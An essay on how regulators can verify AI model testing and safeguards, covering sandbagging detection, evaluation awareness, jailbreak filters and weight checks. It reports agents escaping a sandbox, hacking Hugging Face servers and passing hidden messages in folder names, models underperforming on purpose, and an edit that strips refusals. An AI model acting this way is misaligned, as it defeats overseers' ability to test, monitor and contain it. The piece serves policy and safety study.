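| Yew | Honest, a weak model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling every model honest. After the first phase it wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two models that were sandbagging. The rules encouraged extreme estimates, so the team was probably less certain than the table suggests.

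The methods that need only an endpoint did badly. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. Prompting helped identify Oak, whose hacking score rose by eight points, but other prompts raised the scores of honest models by as much or more. Some of those prompts were unrelated to the task, and a few contained Bible verses.

The most embarrassing false alarm was Yew, which was the team's honest reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators expected a larger model to be more capable, so when Yew kept repeating failed commands, they mistook its incompetence for deceit. A regulator could make the same mistake with a developer's honest but unimpressive model.

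Access to internal activity was more useful. The team trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise the activity that accompanies dishonest statements, and their readings were clearly raised for Cedar across many tasks. But Baobab's harmless verbal habits also raised the readings, and the team couldn't find a clean way to correct for this, so it didn't trust the probes enough to act on their correct warning about Cedar.

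Brief fine-tuning worked best. The team repeatedly trained the suspected model on one correct worked solution from a stronger model, then checked whether its other answers improved. Cedar's scores rose sharply, but the team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges, where later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained ten points on difficult science questions, and the honest reference model gained ten on a set of reasoning tasks, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

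The false alarms matter less to a regulator than they did to the blue team. An official deciding how strong the safeguards should be needs to know what the model can do, and can use the higher score whether the model was hiding its ability or had never learned to show it. The false alarms do matter if the official wants to accuse the model or its developer of deception.

Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag on their own. Both sandbagging models came from one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the tasks had clear right answers. Somebody also has to supply the worked solution, which could be difficult if the new model is better at the task than every other model and most experts. With so few models and a single blue team, the game can't provide the catch rate a regulator would need to calculate how much evidence a pass provides.

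### Better tests and the access they need

Evaluators with an ordinary endpoint can still make their tests more realistic by using untidy files, requests like those people actually make, and tools that fail in believable ways. This is worth doing, but the AI Security Institute's experience with Astra suggests that good models will find the mistakes that remain.

Evaluators can also build tests from real usage, as OpenAI did when it simulated deployments to forecast misbehaviour. For Astra, OpenAI applied the method to 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, with another model imitating the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the conversations it continued, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When a judge had to pick the real conversation from a pair, it chose Astra's continuation 42.6% of the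 time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

Astra received 34 flags for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and Sol received 73. The gap remained when OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned a test. This is much better evidence of improvement than a low score on an artificial scenario, although it concerns OpenAI's own engineers and may not carry over to customers. The rebuilt conversations may also contain clues that they are tests. Li and colleagues found that after they replaced the last nine messages of a conversation, the style of the model that wrote the original still affected how test-like the conversation looked.

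An outside team could run this test through an endpoint if the developer shared the private conversations, but the team would also need to see the model's full reasoning to count how often the model suspected a test.

A more direct method is to find the internal activity that occurs when a model recognises a test, and suppress it while the model works. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made the models look better behaved than they were. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar experiment in which the intervention shifted a model's outputs towards those it gives in real use. To use this method, evaluators need the model's weights or an endpoint through which the developer lets them suppress the activity. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, they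 also have to show that the suppression worked, perhaps by first trying it on a model known to behave differently when tested.

Fine-tuning requires either the weights or a training service on the developer's servers. The o3 experiment required neither, but the researchers had to rewrite the model's reasoning midway, which an ordinary endpoint doesn't allow.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have all of these kinds of access. It proposes that they get whatever the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that it's unnecessary. Apollo would itself benefit from this, but its work on Astra illustrates the need. It could not see the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the obvious model for comparison, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5. The European Commission could probably get the same access by using its right to employee-level access.

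None of this deals fully with a developer that has trained its model on the regulator's tests. One precaution is to write new tests after training ends. OpenAI did this for a scenario in which an automated reviewer blocks a model's action. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. Readers have to trust OpenAI that it wrote the tests after training. A regulator that writes its own tests and keeps them out of the developer's logs can be more confident that the model hasn't trained on them.

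### What Volkswagen's cars can teach a regulator

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test, in which a car drives a fixed pattern on rollers in a laboratory. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software could identify the test from signals such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

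Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. They fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so it was hard to blame the equipment or the standard.

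The group published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after officials refused to approve its diesel models for the following year.

The Volkswagen case supports independent measurement in ordinary use. The university team found the discrepancy without seeing any of the company's software, and repeating the official test would never have revealed it. But the measurements alone didn't settle the matter. Volkswagen offered explanations for sixteen months and confessed when regulators withheld something it needed.

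Comparing most AI developers to Volkswagen is unfair. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test detector on purpose and the company hid it, whereas models seem to acquire test awareness through training meant for other purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish measurements of it. If regulators treated high awareness as proof of cheating, developers would have reason to stop measuring it.

The Volkswagen comparison also makes detection look easier than it is for AI models. A diesel engine emits nitrogen oxides whenever it runs, so one long drive with the right instrument was enough to detect the excess. A model may do something dangerous only once in a million conversations, and no single instrument would register it. Computer scientists later found Volkswagen's test detector in the engine software, but a model's weights contain no such readable instructions, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved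 that some hidden triggers would escape any efficient inspection.

The road measurements were also possible only because anyone could buy or borrow the cars. Before a model is released, the closest equivalent to driving on public roads is the developer's own use of the model, for which the developer keeps the logs.

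## Checking the safeguards as well as the model

Suppose the tests worked, the model didn't deliberately underperform, and everyone agrees that it can break into company networks. The regulator then needs to know what would stop a customer from using it to do so.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two arguments a developer can make for releasing a model. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to do serious harm. Once the model has that skill, the developer must instead show that mitigations keep dangerous people from using it. Both are safety cases, a format that Britain's Ministry of Defence uses to argue from evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

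Anthropic had to make the harder case in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos, less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient for Mythos. Fable 5 was more capable than anything Anthropic had released before, so the argument for releasing it depended on the new safeguards.

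### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos have to apply through a verification programme for either cybersecurity or the life sciences.

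Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable's filters block most biology research and tasks such as penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses) and writing exploits. An older model answers the blocked requests instead. Mythos can do much more of this work. In Anthropic's own test, it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities.

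A regulator who measured only the underlying model's capability would get the same result for both products. Their difference in risk comes from the filters and from who can open an account.

Capability tests still help decide how strong the safeguards have to be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the newer model also falls short of that higher threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have crossed it. Without that score, a regulator can't tell how soon the model will need stronger safeguards.

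### What would verify each safeguard

Trained refusals are part of the model itself, and the developer claims that the model will decline harmful requests even when someone disguises them. To check this, skilled testers need an endpoint with the filters off and, for comparison, a version of the model that doesn't refuse. A bypass that produces a vague or wrong answer gives an attacker little help, and testers can better judge how useful an answer is if they know what the model writes when it answers freely.

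If the developer plans to publish the weights, the testers should also check how easily fine-tuning removes the refusals. Instead of relying on refusals, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI assessed this approach for open protein models in October 2026 and found that it was effective but might not withstand fine-tuning.

Filters are AI systems separate from the model. An input filter checks each request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks each reply before the user sees it. The developer claims that the filters block nearly all harmful exchanges and allow nearly all harmless ones. Testers have to measure both, because a filter could stop every harmful exchange by blocking everything.

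Fable 5 shows that a filter's success rate can mean little. When Anthropic launched the model in June, it said its testing had found no universal jailbreak, a bypass that works across a wide range of harmful requests, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit. The US government responded with export controls that lasted 19 days, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). Anthropic's statement may still have been true, because Amazon's technique was narrower than a universal jailbreak.

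Anthropic then released a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The figure covers one technique that the company already knew about, and an attacker would try others. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, someone who could make a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the company closed the account first. Anthropic says that the few replies that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Outside testers could check this by comparing those replies with the unfiltered model's.

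Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* adds that CAISI, the American testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because this verdict covers both the filter that Amazon's researchers had got past and its replacement, it doesn't help anyone compare the two. It would be more useful to estimate how many hours a skilled attacker would need to get past each one.

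Later changes are also hard to judge from outside. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and the company says its safeguards are just as robust. This is possible if the older filter was mostly stopping harmless requests. Suppose Fable 5.1 would have blocked 1,000 requests and Fable 5.2 blocks 450 of them. If the other 550 are all harmless, the change helps customers without helping attackers. If 2% of them are harmful, the drop in blocks is still 55%, but 11 dangerous requests now get past the filter.

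A regulator could read a sample of the 550 if it had the company's logs. Or it could run the same attacks on both versions, which would require only an endpoint for each. The testers would also have to read the older model's answers to the blocked requests, because those answers could be dangerous too.

Testers also need to know what the filter is meant to stop. Fable 5.1, for instance, lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, so a tester who gets it to find one hasn't bypassed the filter.

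With the right settings, evaluators can test refusals and filters quite well through an endpoint, but they can learn much less this way about safeguards that depend on the developer's staff and buildings.

Checks on users are a good example. Mythos is supposed to be available only to suitable organisations, but testing the model through a working account wouldn't show whether that is true. The regulator would learn more by reading the applications the company accepted and rejected, with its reasons, and by sending in false applications to see how many succeed. It would also want to know what happens after approval, for instance if an employee shares a password. Pogorelec reports that Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a code-scanning product, without joining the cybersecurity programme. This may be safe if the product tightly limits what customers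 can ask, but an audit of the programme alone wouldn't show whether it does.

Account monitoring is supposed to catch people who get past the filters, so that the company can close their accounts before they do much harm. According to Forrester, Anthropic made 30-day retention of all traffic mandatory when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Retention makes monitoring possible, but it doesn't show that anyone would notice an attack. A regulator could test this by opening ordinary accounts, staging misuse, and recording how many the company closed and how quickly. The monitoring staff shouldn't know which accounts are the regulator's. The company's records could show how many banned users had come back.

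Before release there are no customers to monitor, so the regulator would have to test the monitoring system on an earlier model and assume that it will work as well on the new one. Outsiders can do this kind of work. UK AISI, for example, has a team that attacks the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

The developer's last claim is that thieves can't copy the weights. If they can, the other safeguards hardly matter, because the filters and account checks run on the developer's servers and a thief can train the refusals away. To verify the claim, a regulator might hire security testers to try to reach the weights, and examine who is allowed to copy them and how the company would detect a large transfer. The regulator would need records and site visits to do this. Even full access to the weights wouldn't show how well the company guards them.

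A model might also steal its own weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the ways the company tries to prevent harm from models it uses internally. A regulator that checked this security probably couldn't publish much of what it found, because the details would help future thieves. The public would then have to trust the regulator instead of the developer, which is a limited improvement.

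### How long safeguards have withstood expert attack

Some of the best evidence on refusals and filters comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The institute had studied more than thirty frontier systems by then, but that total covers all its research, so it may have tested the safeguards of fewer.

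The institute measured how long an expert needed to get past the biology safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier one took 10 minutes, with a technique that was already public. The later one took over seven hours and required a new technique. That is a large improvement, although every system's safeguards failed eventually. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer, but a novice who finds someone else's universal jailbreak online can skip that work.

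The improvement was also uneven. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (its simulated attackers), reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) that getting past the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with public weights were about fifteen times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Better models don't reliably have better safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on hard science questions explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. A regulator therefore can't assume that a developer with an excellent model has excellent filters, or that a developer with good biology filters has good cyber filters.

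The institute's results from 2026 suggest that cyber safeguards may be catching up. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for content outside biology, although the models and requests differ. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem stopped the institute from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

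Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers have similar software, a regulator should ask how much money, computing power and expert time the easiest successful attack takes, and how many of the attacker's accounts are closed in the process.

Developers and governments also have no agreed framework for rating how severe a jailbreak is, a gap Anthropic has pointed out and proposed a framework to fill. Until they agree on one, a regulator who reads in the Fable 5.1 system card that there is no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak needs to ask what would have counted as critical.

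The institute expects the cost of building a model with any given dangerous skill to keep falling, so some developer will eventually release one with that skill but no safeguards. It still considers strong safeguards on the leading models useful, because they can delay unprotected access to the skill and give defenders time to prepare.

### From attacker effort to estimated risk

A regulator who learns that a safeguard lasted six hours still has to decide whether that is long enough. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through how a hypothetical developer could answer that question. Several of them work at the UK institute. The developer wants to show that an AI assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from novices above a chosen threshold. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than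 $30,000 to spend.

The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests like those an attacker would need answered, and a red team, with bonuses for success, tries to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). This produces a curve for each tester, showing requests answered against time spent.

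Account bans would keep interrupting testing, so the developer doesn't enforce them. Instead, it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. This is a good way to combine safeguards that a single endpoint test couldn't measure together.

The developer then converts effort into risk:

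risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant, then subtracts the risk if nobody had released it.

The safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If an attacker can use Q answers a day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes an extra time E(r), then

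p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q).

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year and each success does €1 billion of damage. With an unprotected model, an attacker who gets 100 answers at five a day has a 10% chance of success after 20 days, and anyone who gives up earlier has none. If half of the attackers last 20 days, an average of one a year will succeed, so the expected damage is €1 billion a year. Suppose the red team then finds that getting 100 answers past the safeguards takes 40 more days. If only a tenth of the attackers last 60 days, the expected damage falls to €200 million. If the expected damage without any assistant would have been €20 million, the assistant adds €180 million a year, and a developer with a threshold of €200 million could release the model.

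But if real attackers needed only 10 extra days, and 35% of them lasted for 30 days, the assistant would add €680 million.

Testing continues after release, because many more people will then be looking for bypasses. Clymer and colleagues have the developer commit to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. They simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example numbers, a month was fast enough, because attackers still needed time to finish their attempts and the risk took three months to cross the threshold.

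Finally, the developer arranges all this as a tree of claims, with evidence for each. The format makes the weak steps fairly easy to find.

The most common problem is that the evidence is often just "expert assessment", which appears at six points in the tree. Experts decide whether the requests are representative, whether the assumptions are cautious enough, and what numbers go into the formula. My illustration depended on how many attackers would persist for 60 days, and few people could estimate that number well for a crime that hardly anyone has attempted. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and accept that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that the developer can choose cautious values, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms.

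The one-month deadline is arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges, and the only evidence that the developer would meet it is the developer's own policy. Anthropic had a new filter for Fable 5 within 19 days, so a month seems feasible, but export controls gave it a strong reason to hurry. The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak wouldn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic.

Fast attacks are a more serious gap. The method suits harms that take weeks of work, such as making a pathogen, but someone who gets a working exploit from a model might use it the same day. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases for future research. A regulator worried about hacking, which Fable's new filter was meant to address, therefore can't rely on the monthly deadline.

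In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. GPT-6 Astra has since underperformed undetected when told to, so a developer using this argument today would need newer evidence that the model behaves the same way for the red team as for customers.

The case doesn't cover expert criminals or governments either. It also assumes that people outside the company probably can't remove the safeguards, though someone who stole the weights could.

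### When a safeguard stops being unverified

A mitigation is unverified if nobody independent has tested it adequately, leaving only the developer's word that it works. The table applies this definition to a filter meant to block hacking requests.

| Level | What the regulator has | Is the filter still unverified? |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | A statement that the filter works | Yes |
| Documented | A description of what the filter should block, how it works and who maintains it | Yes |
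| Tested by the developer | Results from attacks by the developer's own team | Yes |
| Tested independently | Results from outsiders who attacked the release version with suitable access, including how much effort they needed | No, if the test was adequate |
| Monitored in use | Continuing outside tests, with counts of new bypasses and of attacks that the filter missed | No, while the monitoring continues |

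The developer's own test results can be detailed and honest, and they are much better than an assertion that the safeguards work. But the regulator still has to trust that the developer tried hard enough to break its own product.

An independent test has to cover the safeguards customers will face. The institute attacked GPT-5.5 thoroughly, but the configuration problem kept it from verifying the final version of the model's cyber safeguards. Monitoring by the developer alone wouldn't have changed that. A bounty programme, such as Anthropic's for Fable 5, helps because outsiders do the attacking, but the company still reviews what they find.

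A verified safeguard can still be weak. The institute verified that GPT-5.5's earlier cyber safeguards would last about six hours against its experts. A regulator may decide that this isn't enough, but at least it can base the decision on a measurement.

Each safeguard needs its own rating. A developer could have its filters tested independently but only describe how it secures the model's weights, and a good result for the filters would not show whether the weights could be stolen. For Fable, the filters are the obvious place to start. Mythos has more permissive filters, so a regulator should first seek independent evidence about who gets an account and how the company responds to misuse by customers.

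## Whether the model tested is the model people use

A pre-deployment test covers one set of weights, run with particular instructions, tools and filters over a few weeks. Suppose the model in the government team example finishes training in March, and the company's engineers start using it in April. The team tests it in May and finds that the model can exploit twenty-two of the forty flaws with its safeguards off. Customers get it in June. In August the developer trains it further, and in October a customer connects it to software that lets it work unattended for days. How well the May score applies in any other month depends on what has changed, which the regulator may not know.

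### Use inside the company

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that a powerful AI model can do the public much harm before release. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model in secret, and a model working as an agent could pursue unintended goals, even during training. Testing before release therefore suits AI models less well than cars or toys, which can do the public little harm while still in the factory. In the example, the engineers have used the model for a month before the government team first sees it, so the team's findings in May can't undo any harm done in April.

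METR added that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw a model from customers or tell its staff to stop using it, but the weights still exist and someone can steal them. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test it for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and monitor what it does inside the company. METR still thought testing before release was probably necessary, mainly to guard against misuse by customers.

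Internal models may also be more worrying than public ones. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect internal models to be more capable most of the time, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was more capable than public models and ran with fewer safeguards.

### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

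In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, without the filters that customers face, to find the limit of their abilities. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, was also involved.

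The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that server on 8 July to reach the internet. They found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and uploaded a malicious dataset. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

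They also used the internal server as a message board, writing notes to one another in its folder names. About 1,200 agents joined in, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were trying to get the benchmark's solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

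Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The company had logs of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was behind them (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. Some agents had reached the internet through the same server by 26 May, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it need not be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the new escape.

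Pre-deployment access wouldn't have covered the research model, because OpenAI never planned to deploy it. Testing earlier, as METR recommends, wouldn't have been enough, since the agents escaped during a capability test. OpenAI needed a stronger sandbox and someone who would stop the run in June. A regulator could have checked for both, but only with access to the company's systems and records.

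OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very long runs and messages between agents all at once. It may be right about the scale, but Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. A Commission official quoted in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public. Both accounts can be true, because the companies could have told the Commission without telling Parliament, where Benifei sits. But OpenAI made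 the connection only a day before it published, so it can't have given the Commission much notice.

OpenAI might have had no duty to report if the research model had acted alone. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that this model could not have triggered the duty by itself, and that Sol's involvement was the more natural trigger. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages. OpenAI did file a report, but a Commission spokesman wouldn't say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

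### Between the test and the release

Sol went on sale on 9 July, while other copies of it were taking part in the incident. The version sold to customers had filters and stronger safeguards. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that customers get. The results are preliminary, and "can" suggests that the drop is often smaller. A regulator who tested Sol only without the customer safeguards, instructions and software would learn a lot about its abilities but could badly misjudge its behaviour in the product.

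Late training changes matter too. During the same weeks, another internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's server. OpenAI says this model belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. If that difference is a good reason not to judge Astra by the other model's conduct, then a finished model shouldn't be considered safe just because an earlier version with different post-training passed its tests.

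Evaluators often have only an earlier version of the model than the one released, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Two public cases from 2025 show how far versions can differ. Meta submitted an experimental Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, to LMArena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers. It ranked second, but the version Meta released ranked about 32nd. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test, scored a preview of OpenAI's o3 at 75.7% in December 2024. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored 53% at its medium setting.

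In both cases the released model did worse than the one tested, which is less alarming for a regulator worried about dangerous abilities. But a model could also improve after its test without the regulator knowing.

### Checking that it is the same model

The simplest check is a cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same number. The government team could record the hash of the weights it tested in May and compare it with the hash of the weights on the company's servers in June. Someone has to compute the June hash from the file used to serve customers, because a developer that only sends a number could send May's again.

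A model's hash can change with little change in its behavior. Developers often store weights at lower precision to make a model cheaper to run, or rearrange the file for another kind of chip, and either step changes the hash. A matching hash can also mislead, because it covers only the weights. The hundredfold difference that OpenAI measured came from the instructions and software around the model, so the team would need to record those as well, along with the filters and the limits on reasoning.

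Some chips can help prove what software they are running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement of the software it has loaded. The statement can include a hash of the model's weights. The regulator checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, so it doesn't have to trust the hash the developer reports. This is called remote attestation, and Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported a version of it since the H100.

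Attestation covers only the machines that somebody checks. A large developer uses many thousands of chips, and could send some customers' requests to machines that the regulator has never seen. The developer also has physical access to the hardware, which makes attestation less reliable. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

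A regulator that can only query a model through an endpoint can check whether the model has changed by comparing outputs. It saves many answers to a fixed set of prompts, collects new answers to the same prompts a month later, and tests whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied this kind of test to companies that host Meta's open Llama models, using the published weights to produce reference answers. They found that 11 of 31 endpoints gave a different pattern of answers. With about ten answers per prompt, their method had a median 77% chance of detecting the alterations they tried.

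Comparing outputs can catch faults that a hash would miss. For several weeks in 2025, errors in Anthropic's serving infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse without any change to the weights. But the regulator can't tell from a difference in outputs whether the change is dangerous. A new default instruction might harmlessly reword every answer, while a change that helps one attacker in a million would not show up in the usual answers. A developer that recognises the regulator's account could also route that account's prompts to the May model, so the regulator should buy ordinary accounts and vary its prompts.

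If the developer is cooperative, an inspector probably only needs to watch the company compute the hash on its own servers, then compare outputs from anonymous accounts after release, because an honest mix-up is much more likely than an elaborate fraud. None of these checks would show that the May test was any good.

### Updates, tools and longer runs

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had started to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company's tests and a trial with users had looked good, but none of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model between its launch in May 2024 and that episode, all under the same name, so test results from May 2024 would have been a rather poor guide to the model customers were using in April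 2025.

Customers can also change what a model can do without altering its weights. The customer in the October example might give the model a browser, the company's passwords and a memory that lasts from one task to the next. The government team used ordinary hacking tools in May, so it has some idea of what tools add, but it couldn't have tried software that didn't exist yet.

Longer runs give a model more chances to do something it shouldn't. If an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance each hour of exceeding its permissions, the chance that it does so is about 0.02% in a two-hour test and about 0.7% over three days. A customer who runs a hundred such agents for three days has a roughly even chance of at least one exceeding its permissions. This assumes that the hourly chance stays constant, which is probably too optimistic. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to probe the sandbox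 and join the message board the longer they worked, and that some had reasoning budgets far beyond those in its products.

A hundred agents may also do things that one can't. METR found that the agents on the message board reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to run experiments that gave the others information. The government team could have tested its model one agent at a time indefinitely without learning this.

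### When anyone can change the weights

If the developer publishes the weights, the version that people use is whichever one they choose to make. In 2023, researchers removed nearly all the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model with less than $200 of fine-tuning. Later work made even that unnecessary. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the internal activity of thirteen open chat models on harmful and harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction r in the model's activity. If r has length one, then replacing each activity vector x with

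x′ = x − (x·r)r

removes the part of x that lies along r. The models then largely stopped refusing harmful requests and lost little of their general ability. Anyone can build the same edit permanently into the weights and pass the file on.

For a model like this, even the score of thirty-one flaws that the government team got by retraining it will become outdated as people find better tools and training methods. The developer can't monitor copies on other people's machines or update their filters.

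Open models are now close behind closed ones. In June 2026, the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on a popular leaderboard, according to Stanford figures cited by CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank. CEPS argues that a closed developer's restraint works only until an open model catches up. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte per weight, it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, which is too much for a home computer but not for a rented server.

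Open weights also have defensive uses. During the attack, Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the analysis Hugging Face needed, according to Fortune (2026), so Hugging Face ran an open Chinese model on its own machines.

### Which changes should trigger a new test

A supporter of pre-deployment testing can accept most of this and reply that the May test was only a baseline, and that the regulator tests the model again when it changes materially. This is a good reply for models whose weights stay with the developer, but it depends on a workable definition of "material".

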